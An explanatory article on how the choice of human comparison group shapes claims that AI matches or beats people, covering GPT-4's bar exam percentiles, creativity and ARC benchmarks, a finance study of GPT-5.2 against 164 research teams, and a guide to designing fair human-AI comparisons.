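In Microsoft's studies, the physicians' scores ranged from 20% to 47%, depending on the cases and on what they could look up, while the AI's score barely changed. The choice of people matters even more when a claim ranks an AI system among them, for example by giving it a percentile or calling it "above average". The same AI score on a law exam, a creativity test or a collection of puzzles can lead to very different conclusions, depending on the people it is compared with.

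### GPT-4 and the people who take the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which is half multiple choice and half essays.

The organisation that writes this exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for a source in the percentile charts that Illinois used to publish for its own, similar exam. On the chart for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. On the latest chart for a July exam, GPT-4's score is at only about the 68th.

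The charts differ because different people take the exam in the two months. Most February takers are retaking the exam after failing in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 takers (60%) were repeating the exam, compared with about 23% of July takers nationally. Repeat takers also pass less often. In Illinois in February 2023, 35% of them passed, while 62% of first-time takers did.

A percentile is the share of people who score lower, so adding weaker people to the group raises it. Let r be the share of repeat takers, and let F₁ and F₂ be the shares of first-time and repeat takers who score below GPT-4. Its percentile is then

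(1 − r)F₁ + rF₂

Suppose that GPT-4 beats 62% of first-time takers of the bar exam and 90% of repeat takers. The same score would be at the 68th percentile if 23% of all takers were repeating the exam, and at the 79th if 60% were. For it to reach the 90th, February's first-time takers would probably also have to be weaker than July's.

Martínez then estimated GPT-4's position among first-time takers, using a normal distribution based on official averages and pass rates, and among those who passed. Removing everyone below the usual pass mark of 270 has a large effect. About 62% of first-time takers score below GPT-4, but 31% score below 270, so the share of successful takers whom it beats is

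(0.62 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) = 0.45

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers in Illinois | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July takers in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The paper's abstract gives 48th instead of 45th for those who passed, which is the value its tables show for a score of 300.

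According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who originally gave GPT-4 the exam reject Martínez's conclusion. The lower two rows depend on assumptions about how scores are distributed, but the drop from the 90th to the 68th percentile does not, because it comes from reading the July chart instead of the February one.

The score of 298 is itself uncertain. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half and got 75.6% right, compared with 75.7% originally. But the lawyers who graded the essays didn't report using an official marking guide or having any training in bar exam grading, and at first they didn't grade blind.

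GPT-4 also got more of the multiple-choice questions right when the prompt included worked examples (79.5%) than when it gave only a bare instruction to answer (70.9%). By choosing the prompt and the comparison group, someone could therefore place GPT-4 anywhere from the 48th percentile (bare instruction, compared with those who passed) to the 95th (worked examples, compared with July takers).

Of the four groups, people who passed are the best comparison for a claim about lawyers, though an imperfect one, because they have just revised for the exam and have little experience of practising law. GPT-4 is also long out of date, so none of these figures describes current models.

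### Ten unrelated words

A study published in *Scientific Reports* in January 2026 compared over 100,000 people with nine AI systems on a test of verbal creativity. Participants had four minutes to name ten words as different in meaning as possible. A program scored each list by how far apart the meanings were, estimated from how people use the words in large collections of text. "Cat" and "dog" are close in meaning, so naming both lowers the score.

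*Is AI more creative than us?*, from the European Commission's research news service CORDIS, reports that GPT-4 scored higher than the average person and Gemini Pro scored about the same as the average person, but the top 10% of people beat every AI system tested. A headline could report either result. The University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most – but not all – humans* includes both.

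An AI system can score well above the human average and still fall below the average of the upper half of people. If human scores follow a bell curve, the upper half average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, and the top tenth average 1.75. A system half a standard deviation above the mean would beat 69% of people but score below the average of both groups.

Losing to the top tenth is also less informative than it sounds. If the researchers chose that group by its scores on this test, any system scoring below the top tenth loses to it by definition. Some of its members were lucky with their ten words and would score lower if they took the test again, just as the top-rated peer reviewers owed part of their lead to generous ratings.

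The study also compared people and AI on haikus, film plot summaries and short stories. The most creative people again did better than the AI systems, especially on the haikus and plot summaries.

The test scores each list of words separately, so it doesn't penalise a model for giving nearly the same list every time. GPT-4 used "microscope" in 70% of its lists and "elephant" in 60%. The most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of their lists. If lists are independent, two from GPT-4 have a 49% chance of both containing "microscope", while two people have a 0.02% chance of both naming "car". GPT-4 might be a better source of one unusual list than the average person, but a hundred people would be a better source of a hundred different lists.

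The test may also not measure creativity in AI at all. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) argue in *Beyond Divergent Creativity* that it rewards novelty but ignores whether an idea is appropriate, which most definitions of creativity also require. The language models they tested scored lower than two baselines with no creative ability. People's scores on the test correlate with their performance on creative writing and problem solving, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Is that AI platform more creative than you?*. This makes the test useful for comparing people, but the correlation may not hold for language models, which can be good at finding words with distant meanings for different reasons.

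GPT-4 and Gemini Pro both date from 2023, although the University of Toronto called the systems in the study "current AI models". Newer models won't necessarily do better, since GPT-4 Turbo scored much worse than the older GPT-4. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well the models of late 2026 would do.

### Puzzles that somebody can solve

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

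In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,729 online workers, most of whom received $10 for trying five randomly chosen puzzles, with three attempts at each. On average, the workers solved 76.2% of the 400 training puzzles and 64.2% of the 400 harder evaluation puzzles. Yet for 790 of the 800 puzzles (98.8%), at least one of the ten or so people who tried the puzzle solved it.

People can therefore collectively solve nearly all of these puzzles, even though a typical worker fails on about a third of the harder ones. The 98.8% pools the successes of many people, so no individual has to solve everything. The calculation is the same as for the best of ten AI runs, with ten people in place of the runs. If only 35% of people can solve a puzzle, there is a 98.7% chance (1 − 0.65^10) that at least one person in a group of ten can solve it. In a set of such puzzles, the group would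 solve nearly all of them, but the average person would fail on about two thirds.

People's scores also varied widely around the average. Of those who worked on the evaluation puzzles, 33.8% solved every puzzle they tried and 16.7% solved none. About a quarter dropped out early, and LeGris and colleagues calculate that the true average could be between 55.9% and 68.9%, depending on how the dropouts would have done.

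LeGris and colleagues describe the average as "how a paid Internet worker from Amazon Mechanical Turk will typically do" at that rate of pay. They consider the pooled figure a better measure of human competence because it shows whether any person can solve a puzzle in principle. The pooled figure shows that few puzzles are broken or impossible, but it is an unfair standard for a single AI system, which would have to match the combined successes of about ten people.

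When the study appeared, the best AI system in the comparison scored below both human figures, solving 42% of the evaluation puzzles in two guesses, compared with 60.2% for the average worker and 97.8% for the workers combined. By November 2026, *Results* from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, listed GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98.5% each on ARC-AGI-1, the original type of puzzle, and at about 94% to 96% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize keeps the puzzles for its official scores private, so the 98.5% and the workers' averages come from different puzzles. The difference is still large enough to leave little doubt that these models now outperform the typical worker.

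### Games that two people in ten can finish

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games that come without instructions. Players must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, people can solve 100% of the games, while leading AI systems scored below 1% at launch.

The 100% follows from how the foundation chose the games. It paid members of the public $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they finished, and had about ten people try each game. A game could enter the test only if at least two of them completed every level. Otherwise it went back to its developer for changes. The foundation also excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort.

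ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports how ordinary players did on the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. In total, players finished a game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The private games, which provide the official scores, are harder, but the payment scheme gave people a reason to abandon a difficult game for an easier one. Half of the unsuccessful attempts in the whole study lasted less than six minutes, although players had at least 20, so 42% probably understates what patient players could do.

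An AI system's score depends on how many moves it needs as well as on which levels it completes. If it takes a moves on a level and the human reference is h moves, it scores

(h/a)²

with a limit slightly above 100%. A system that needs twice as many moves as the reference gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more.

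At launch, the human reference was the second-best of ten first-time players, The Decoder reported. In April, ARC Prize replaced this with the median player, because on at least one level a single unlucky choice early on could make the second-best score impossible to match. But the median covers only people who completed the level. In a game that two of 12 people finished, the reference for the last level is the slower of the two. A system that scores 100% has therefore matched the typical finisher, who may be a much better player than the typical participant.

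The LessWrong user momom2 called the contrast between 100% and under 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had chosen its measures to get the result it wanted. Momom2 objected that the test defines the human score as 100% instead of measuring an average, and that squaring further lowers any score below the reference. The user roughly estimated that the average person would score between 40% and 80%.

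The accusation goes too far. ARC Prize published its rules and much of its data, and it squares efficiency so that a system that wins by trying moves at random gets little credit. But the objection to comparing the human and AI figures is right, because the human 100% is the share of games that at least two people finished, while the AI figure is an efficiency score. A person who completed every level with twice the reference number of moves would get an efficiency score of 25%.

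### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The test conditions for the AI models were also in dispute. The official test gave models a five-sentence prompt and no tools. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI objected that this set-up discarded the model's earlier reasoning. OpenAI's model tripled its scores when it could keep that reasoning and condense the record of a long game.

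ARC Prize kept the set-up so plain because software built for these games can contain a lot of human insight. With one such program, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. This concern hardly applies to OpenAI's two settings, which weren't designed for the games, and people also remember what they were thinking a few moves ago. ARC Prize now reports results both from its standard set-up and with the memory features that each company provides.

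| Date (2026) | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

The July score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with the memory features.

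GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median finisher on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The best models have passed the stricter standard, so the average person's score no longer matters when judging them. They still cost far more than people do. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, compared with about $13, before bonuses, for each game a person attempted.

The reference still matters for scores in the middle of the range. If momom2's estimate is right, Claude Opus 5's score of 30.2% was between 38% and 75% of the average person's score, though readers could easily take it to mean less than a third of human ability. ARC Prize could settle the question by publishing the mean score of all its participants, including those who got stuck.

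### A scale based on the world's population

Every test so far has its own group of people, so "above average" on one can't be compared with "above average" on another. Romero and colleagues propose rating each test question by the share p of the world's population who would answer it correctly. The question's level is

L = −log_B(p)

where B is the base of the logarithm. With B = 10, a question that 10% of people would get right is at level 1, one that 1% would get right is at level 2, and one that 0.1% would get right is at level 3. An AI system that reliably answers level-3 questions can do something that one person in a thousand can. Romero and colleagues want separate scales for different abilities, such as logical reasoning and attention, because a system can be far above most people in one and below them in another.

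The reference population is the same for every question, so nobody can raise a system's standing by comparing it with people who failed last time. Finding p is difficult because nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues start with existing results, such as those from PISA, an international study of 15-year-olds. One PISA question asks for a man's walking speed, given the length of his steps and a formula, and 19% of the students answered it correctly. A language model receives the question, the 19% figure and a description of the students, then estimates how the world's population would do, taking account of age, schooling, forgetting and health.

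The estimate can change the level considerably. The question is at level 0.72 if 19% of the world would also succeed, but at level 1.30 if only 5% would because many adults have forgotten their algebra.

To check such estimates, Romero and colleagues gave language models the results of one subgroup, such as women or younger participants, and asked them to predict the results of everyone who took the test. On a set of reasoning tests called ICAR, the predictions were off by three to four percentage points on average, compared with about seven if the subgroup's own results were used unchanged.

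The language models did much worse on TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, where their average error was 12 to 16 points. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted results, so by that measure the models made the estimates worse.

Even the good result on ICAR doesn't show that estimates for the whole world are accurate. In the check, the subgroup belonged to the larger group and everyone had taken the test, but the world's population includes many people unlike any of the test takers, and there is no true figure to compare the estimates with. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that language models have Western and English-speaking biases and that the errors on TIMSS grew with cultural distance.

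Errors in p also matter more for hard questions, because the scale is logarithmic. Overestimating p by three percentage points lowers a question's level from 0.30 to 0.28 if half the world can answer it, but from 2 to 1.40 if only 1% can. The levels are therefore least certain at the high end, where people most want to know whether AI has overtaken them.

The choice of B is also a problem, because the same level in two abilities can stand for very different shares of people until someone recalibrates the levels. The levels start at 0 and come from an existing scheme, which Romero and colleagues used to rate how much each question demands of each ability. They had assumed that each step up makes success ten times rarer. They now estimate that one step makes it about 32 times rarer for the length of a task, five times rarer for knowledge, and hardly rarer for comprehension.

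A question that few people can answer isn't always difficult, either. If only the 8,000 inhabitants of a small town know the name of its bakery, a question asking for that name is at level 6, because one person in a million can answer it. Romero and colleagues also point out that the world's population includes babies and people with dementia, which makes "human level" easier to reach than if the comparison were with healthy, educated adults.

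For decisions about a particular job, the people who do that job (physicians, for diagnosis) are usually a better standard than humanity as a whole. Romero and colleagues suggest placing such groups on the same scale as the AI systems. That requires measured results from each group. For American lawyers, the first step would be to get the bar exam's score distributions, which its publisher doesn't release.

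## Financial data analysis, with AI given the task of 164 research teams

A full set of human results is available for one kind of financial research, unlike for the bar exam. In early 2021, before AI systems could do such work, 164 teams answered the same six questions from the same data. In 2026, three researchers published a study that had an AI model do the task 158 times and compared its full set of answers with the teams'.

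### Six trends in 720 million trades

Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Standard Errors*, describe the human experiment, which they called #fincap. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse supplied 720 million trade records from 2002 to 2018. They cover futures on the EuroStoxx 50, an index of large companies in the euro area. Each team had to estimate the average yearly percentage change in six quantities:

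- market efficiency, meaning how closely prices follow a random walk
- the realized spread, roughly the gross profit that traders with standing offers make from those who accept the offers
- clients' share of trading volume
- the realized spread that clients pay
- the share of client trades made through market orders, which accept the best price available
- clients' trading revenue relative to their volume

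The teams had one or two members each, and 52% included an associate or full professor. They worked in secret from one another for about ten weeks. Everyone who completed the project became a co-author of the paper, so nobody needed a striking result to get published.

Some questions left little room for choice, for example because the data mark which trades belong to clients. But to estimate a trend in efficiency, a team had to choose a measure, a time scale, a statistical model and a way of handling extreme values. Menkveld and colleagues call the resulting disagreement between teams "non-standard error". They use "error" to mean erratic variation, not mistakes, because they think there is no single right way to do the analysis.

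### 158 runs of GPT-5.2

Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, gave the task to a December 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Their agreement with Deutsche Börse didn't allow them to show the data to the model, so they gave it the teams' instructions, a description of the data and a few sample rows. The model wrote a program, which the researchers ran on their own computers. If the program crashed or left out a result, the model was given the error message and could try again, up to eight times by default.

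The table shows the estimates that the teams and the AI runs reported, in percent per year. The "middle half" is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and the "middle 80%" is the distance between the 10th and 90th.

| Trend | Median, AI | Median, people | Middle half, AI | Middle half, people | Middle 80%, AI | Middle 80%, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.2 | −1.1 | 4.2 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 27.3 |
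| Realized spread | −0.2 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 7.5 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.7 | −3.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Clients' realized spread | −0.8 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 16.2 | 27.1 |
| Market orders' share of client trades | 0.5 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 120.2 | 2.5 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 21.4 | 11.5 | 248.5 |

The human and AI medians are never more than about one percentage point apart. Huang and colleagues conclude that the AI estimates differ more from the human ones on complex questions, such as efficiency, than on simple ones. That is roughly true in percentage points, but people also disagreed more on the complex questions. The middle half of the human estimates for efficiency spans 6.7 points, and the gap in medians is 0.9 points, or 13% of that range. For the simpler question of clients' share of volume, the gap is 0.4 points out of 1.2, or 33%.

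The researchers also used the Anderson-Darling test, which checks whether two samples could plausibly come from the same distribution. They found a significant difference for every trend except the overall realized spread. The test statistic was highest for the two simplest questions, clients' share of volume and the share of market orders.

The middle 80% of the AI estimates spanned a narrower range than the human teams' for five of the six trends, but the middle half was narrower for only three.

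People gave most of the extreme answers. One team reported that market efficiency rose by 74,491% a year, and another that clients' realized spread fell by 6,275,383% a year. Removing the second answer reduces the standard deviation of the human estimates for clients' spread from 490,024% to 245%. Because a single answer can have this much effect, both studies rely on medians and percentiles.

### One question, two opposite examples

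The question about market orders could supply an example for either side. An AI enthusiast could cite the human team that estimated that market orders' share of client trades fell by 452.9% a year, which is impossible because a share can't fall by more than 100%. The median AI estimate was a rise of 0.5%. A critic of AI could cite the AI run that reported a rise of 981.1% a year, a rate at which even a share that started at 1% would pass 100% within two years. The median human estimate was almost exactly zero.

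The full distributions show how typical such examples are. About a tenth of the AI runs reported a rise of 120% or more, while 90% of the human teams reported 1% or less. GPT-5.2 therefore had a recurring problem on this question, possibly because the data only identify market orders from November 2009 onwards. The instructions include this limitation, but a program that treated all earlier trades as non-market orders would find an enormous increase. By contrast, the human estimate of −6,275,383% was a single outlier, since the other teams' estimates for clients' spread ranged from −2,897% to 870%.

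### Why the researchers call the differences "errors"

Huang and colleagues define an "AI error" as a departure from the human distribution, because they take the human results to reflect accepted practice. They add that some human choices are debatable and may bias the results, so an AI "error" can in effect correct a human error. They take no position on whether the humans or the AI are right. In a short note also titled *AI "Errors"*, Menkveld says that treating people as the gold standard "can be debated".

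Their main example of a helpful AI error concerns how to calculate a trend. Suppose a quantity alternates daily between 40 and 50, with no long-term trend. It rises by 25% one day and falls by 20% the next, which averages +2.5% a day. Multiplying by 250 trading days gives a rise of 625% a year, although a straight line fitted to the same data would be almost flat.

For market efficiency, 58% of the human teams averaged relative changes in this way, and 32% used daily data. GPT-5.2 fitted a trend line in all 158 runs and almost never used daily data. Huang and colleagues describe the bias from averaging daily changes as downward, and daily data do extend the lower end of the efficiency estimates. For clients' share of volume, daily data extend the upper end instead, as in the example. Either way, an AI system that copied the human distribution perfectly would also copy this mistake.

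O'Donovan (2026), in *AI "Errors": Discussion slides*, recommends keeping the word "error" for clear mistakes, such as faulty code or wrong units, and calling defensible differences "divergences". By that standard, the AI estimate of +981.1% is an error and the preference for trend lines is a divergence.

### Estimates recalculated from standard choices

To find out which choices caused the differences, the researchers listed the main decisions for each question and the common options for each decision. For efficiency, this gives 1,440 possible combinations. They matched every team and every AI run to the closest combination and used the estimate it produces. The chart in Menkveld's note shows these recalculated estimates, which can look very different from the reported ones:

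| | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency, median as reported | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| Market efficiency, median recalculated | 3.5 | −4.8 |
| Market orders, middle 80% as reported | 120.2 | 2.5 |
| Market orders, middle 80% recalculated | 0.5 | 104.8 |

The gap between the efficiency medians grows from 0.9 to 8.3 points. For market orders, the recalculation reverses which side has the wider spread. This is probably because it replaces each program with a standard one, which removes the AI's coding mistakes. It may also remove sensible adjustments that people made. Huang and colleagues suggest that some teams had tuned their treatment of outliers to remove extreme estimates.

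The recalculated figures help trace a difference to a particular choice, but they poorly reflect the results each side submitted. Menkveld and colleagues had already found that recalculated estimates are weak predictors of the ones teams reported. The matching also differed, because the human teams described their own choices in a questionnaire, while GPT-5.2 classified the choices in the AI programs.

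### Many runs of one model are not many researchers

O'Donovan's most important objection is that the AI estimates may have a narrower spread partly because the 158 runs are like one judge on many days, whereas the 164 teams are like many judges. A judge may give different sentences for similar crimes on different days, but different judges also vary in how strict they are.

Write an analyst's estimate as

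x = μ + a + e

where μ is the average over all analysts, a is this analyst's lasting preference for certain methods, and e is what changes when the same analyst starts afresh. If a and e are independent, with variances σₐ² and σₑ², estimates from many different analysts have a variance of σₐ² + σₑ². Repeated estimates from one analyst have a variance of only σₑ². GPT-5.2's estimates would therefore vary less than the teams' even if it behaved exactly like a typical team. A matched comparison would need one team that could repeat the project 158 times without remembering its earlier attempts.

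The same problem affects the centre of the distribution. If the average of n runs of one model serves as an estimate for AI models in general, its error has a variance of

σₐ² + σₑ²/n

where σₐ² now measures how much models differ from one another. More runs shrink the second term but not the first. For a claim about AI in general, 158 runs of GPT-5.2 are not much better than a sample of one model.

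Huang and colleagues repeated the efficiency analysis with three older OpenAI models and found the choices "qualitatively similar", but their pooled figures for all four models suggest an important difference. Of the 620 runs, 443 fitted a trend line and 169 averaged relative changes. All 158 of GPT-5.2's runs fitted a trend line, so the 169 came from the older models' 462 runs. That is about 37%, which is closer to the human 58% than to GPT-5.2's zero. None of the 620 runs used any outlier treatment, compared with 34% of the human teams.

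Models from another company used different methods. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave a similar task, with data on an American stock fund, to 100 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Claude Opus 4.6. 87% of the Sonnet agents but none of the Opus agents measured efficiency using autocorrelation, which measures how well one price change predicts the next. Overall, 58% of the agents used it, but with equal numbers of each model the figure would have been about 44%. There is no obvious reference population of AI analysts for deciding which mix is right.

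Their follow-up, *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), reports that much of the spread came from differences between the two models, and that the agents still explored fewer options than people had. So adding more models to Huang and colleagues' study would probably widen the AI distribution, though it might still be narrower than the human one.

Separate runs may not be independent. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs, agents with access to each other's files found and copied other agents' work, so the researchers isolated the agents for the real experiment.

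### Time, feedback and failed runs

People could look at the data, notice an absurd result and rethink their method. They also had to defend their choices in a short paper. GPT-5.2 wrote its program without seeing the full data and could revise the program only if it crashed or failed an automatic check. O'Donovan asks whether the differences come from the model or the prompt, and suggests testing prompts that require the model to discuss outliers or to criticise its own plan first. The way GPT-5.2 worked probably doesn't explain its preference for trend lines, since Gao and Xiao's agents could explore their data freely and none of them averaged relative changes either.

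The human estimates in the comparison are also first attempts. The teams later received comments from two reviewers, saw the five best-rated papers and could revise their answers. Over all the stages, the average width of the middle half of the human estimates fell by 47%, from 7.2 to about 3.8 points. The AI average for the six trends is 4.5 points, so the AI estimates agree with one another more closely than the teams' first answers but less closely than their final ones. First attempts are the fairer comparison because GPT-5.2 received no such feedback, and in the last stage teams could adopt another team's result.

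The 164 teams are those, out of 168, that completed every stage. Huang and colleagues don't say how many AI runs they started, so readers can't tell how many failed.

### What GPT-5.2 may already have known

The trade data are confidential, but a paper about the human experiment has been online since November 2021, and GPT-5.2 may have learned from it. Huang and colleagues told the model not to use that paper. They also gave it the first halves of several passages, and it didn't reproduce the second halves, but they acknowledge that a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), which uses AI agents to re-analyse published studies, has the same problem and includes no test of whether an agent is remembering a paper or analysing it independently.

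Huang and colleagues say any such knowledge would most plausibly make the AI more like the human teams, so the true differences would be larger than the ones they found. That is true if the model learned what most teams did. But the paper also warns that averaging daily relative changes can produce very noisy estimates, and mentions fitting a trend as an alternative. A model that had learned this advice would avoid a common human method and so differ more from the teams.

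### No answer key

Nobody knows the true trends, so an estimate close to the human median isn't necessarily accurate. As a stricter human standard, Huang and colleagues selected the eight teams that had strong research records, fully reproducible code and high ratings from reviewers. In the recalculated estimates, these teams' median for efficiency was −4.5%, close to the −4.8% for all teams and far from the AI's 3.5%.

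The recalculated estimates from the same eight teams weaken the claim that AI estimates are less spread out. The middle half of the teams' estimates was 2.1 points wide for the realized spread, compared with 9.1 for the AI, and 3.4 points wide for clients' spread, compared with 6.4 for the AI. The AI estimates were closer together on the other four trends. Eight teams are too few to be conclusive, and they could agree on a wrong answer. O'Donovan proposes choosing a correct answer for #fincap and testing which prompts and feedback bring AI closer to it. Simulated trades with a known trend would provide a correct answer without anyone having to decide which team was right.

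## How to run a fair comparison

The finance study had complete results for both people and AI, which few such comparisons have. Its weaknesses came from choices the researchers made before the first run, such as treating one model as representative of AI in general. Such problems are often easy to fix during planning and impossible to fix afterwards, so the order of the steps matters.

An insurer might want to know whether an AI agent should settle small claims for car damage, which its claims handlers settle now.

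### The decision and the people

The insurer should first write down the decision that the result will inform, because that decision determines who belongs in the human baseline. If the agent would take over the handlers' work, the baseline is the current handlers, including the slow and new ones, on ordinary days. If it would take on disputes that now go to a senior specialist, the baseline is that specialist. If the handlers already write their letters with a chatbot, the agent has to beat a handler using a chatbot, because that is what it would replace.

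Claims about general ability need a broader group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the Google DeepMind framework that proposed the sample of educated adults, divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition. For each faculty, a system's profile gives the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. The framework's strongest profile is the 99th percentile on all ten. The researchers considered requiring the best score in the sample instead, but the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to quantify.

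The insurer would learn little from such a profile, and the DeepMind researchers themselves consider it critical to test a system on the actual work before using it. A safety team that wants to know the most AI can do needs an upper-bound evaluation with a generous budget.

### Tasks drawn before anyone has seen results

The insurer can list every small claim from the past year and let a random-number generator pick 200. People who choose by hand tend to pick claims that seem interesting, and those are rarely typical.

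The sample may need to include extra claims of a rare but important type, and the analysis then has to weight each type by how often it occurs. Suppose that 95% of claims are simple and 5% are disputed, and the insurer tests 100 of each. The agent settles 90% of the simple claims and 40% of the disputed ones correctly, while the handlers manage 80% and 85%. A plain average of the two groups puts the handlers ahead by 82.5% to 65%. Weighting the groups by how often they occur puts the agent ahead by 87.5% to about 80%. The insurer should also look at the two groups separately, since the obvious arrangement here is to give the agent only the simple claims.

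OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) shows how to draw a sample for a much broader claim. It covers 44 mainly digital occupations, chosen because they had the largest total pay in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and at least three reviewers checked each task. The benchmark leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, company software or conversations with other people, so a high score is weaker evidence about whole jobs than about self-contained tasks with written instructions.

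The DeepMind framework also recommends keeping the tasks private, so that systems can't have learned the answers in training, and having an independent party audit both the tasks and the results. The insurer's old claims have an advantage over most benchmarks because they have probably never been online. The insurer should also decide in advance what would justify dropping a claim from the test, such as a missing photograph. Otherwise someone may find reasons to remove the claims on which the favoured side did badly.

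### The same conditions, or a reason for the difference

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people and AI the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. It favours testing a whole AI system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. Access to tools can change what a test measures. A question about a historical event tests memory if the system must rely on what it has learned, but it tests web search if the system can look up the answer. Researchers can choose either version, provided that people get the same access.

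Some differences between the agent's and the handlers' conditions are sensible, as long as the insurer states them and gives its reasons. The agent may receive a claim as plain text while the handler sees it in the company's software, and the insurer doesn't need to slow the agent to human speed if faster work would benefit the business. Pay is easier to get wrong. METR and ARC Prize both paid people in ways that rewarded abandoning a hard task for an easier one, so the handlers should get an hourly wage and a bonus for quality, with no reward for moving on to another claim.

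Both sides should also get the same number of attempts, but one attempt can include producing several drafts and choosing among them. In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-5 produce four versions of its work and used another copy of GPT-5 to pick the best. This is fair because a customer could do the same without knowing the right answer. It would be unfair to have the experts grade all four versions and count only the highest grade.

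The same experiment used a long prompt that told GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and look for layout faults. The prompt increased the share of runs with such checks from 15% to 97% and raised GPT-5's win rate against people by five percentage points. The insurer should develop its own prompt on a separate set of old claims to avoid fitting the prompt to the test. The handlers should also get practice if the format is new to them, as the dispute over nested sentences showed.

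Another condition is how much the instructions explain. GPT-5's work got worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut its instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find certain figures. People might also do worse with vaguer instructions, so a company whose managers write vague requests would need to test both people and AI on those requests.

### How many runs

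The insurer should fix the number of runs before it starts, because someone who can stop at any time may stop when the results look good. It also has to divide its budget between new tasks and repeated ones. Suppose that the agent's scores, out of 100, vary with a standard deviation of 30 points from task to task, and of another 30 points between runs of the same task. With T tasks and k runs of each, the standard error of the average is

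√(30²/T + 30²/(Tk))

Running 50 tasks once each gives a standard error of 6 points. Running each task five times reduces it to 4.6, and no number of extra runs would bring it below 4.2. Running 100 tasks once each also gives 4.2, for less than half the price of running 50 tasks five times. New tasks are therefore a better use of money if the insurer only wants an average. The insurer still needs repeated runs to learn whether the agent would treat the same claim the same way on two different days. It could run a random 40 of the 200 claims ten times each.

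### Blind grading, with human work in the pile

In GDPval, experts from the relevant occupation received a request, its source files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. They then ranked the pieces. Each comparison took over an hour on average. On a public set of 220 tasks, every model produced three pieces of work per task, and three experts compared each piece with the human version.

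The human work has to go through the same grading because experts find faults in almost anything. The software maintainers in METR's study, for example, turned down about a third of the human code that their own projects had once accepted. On GDPval, as on the Remote Labor Index, a model would equal the professionals if it matched or beat their work about half the time, or slightly more often if there are ties. Of the seven models that Patwardhan and colleagues tested on GDPval, the best, Claude Opus 4.1, did so 47.6% of the time. The test may have given people a slight advantage, because the professional who wrote each request also supplied the human answer and so knew what the request meant.

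Removing the names doesn't guarantee that graders are blind. Patwardhan and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Such clues could influence the ratings of a grader with strong feelings about AI. After graders finish rating, researchers can ask them to guess which work came from AI and check whether those who guessed correctly rated it differently.

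Two experts agreed on only 71% of the comparisons, so each piece of work needs more than one grader. When other experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to a person's, they judged it better than the person's in 23% of their ratings. They judged it unfit for use in about 29%, including about 3% in which it would have been catastrophic, for instance by insulting a customer or recommending fraud. In the rest, GPT-5's work was usable but weaker than the person's. A win rate counts all of these as equal losses, so graders should also record how serious each failure is.

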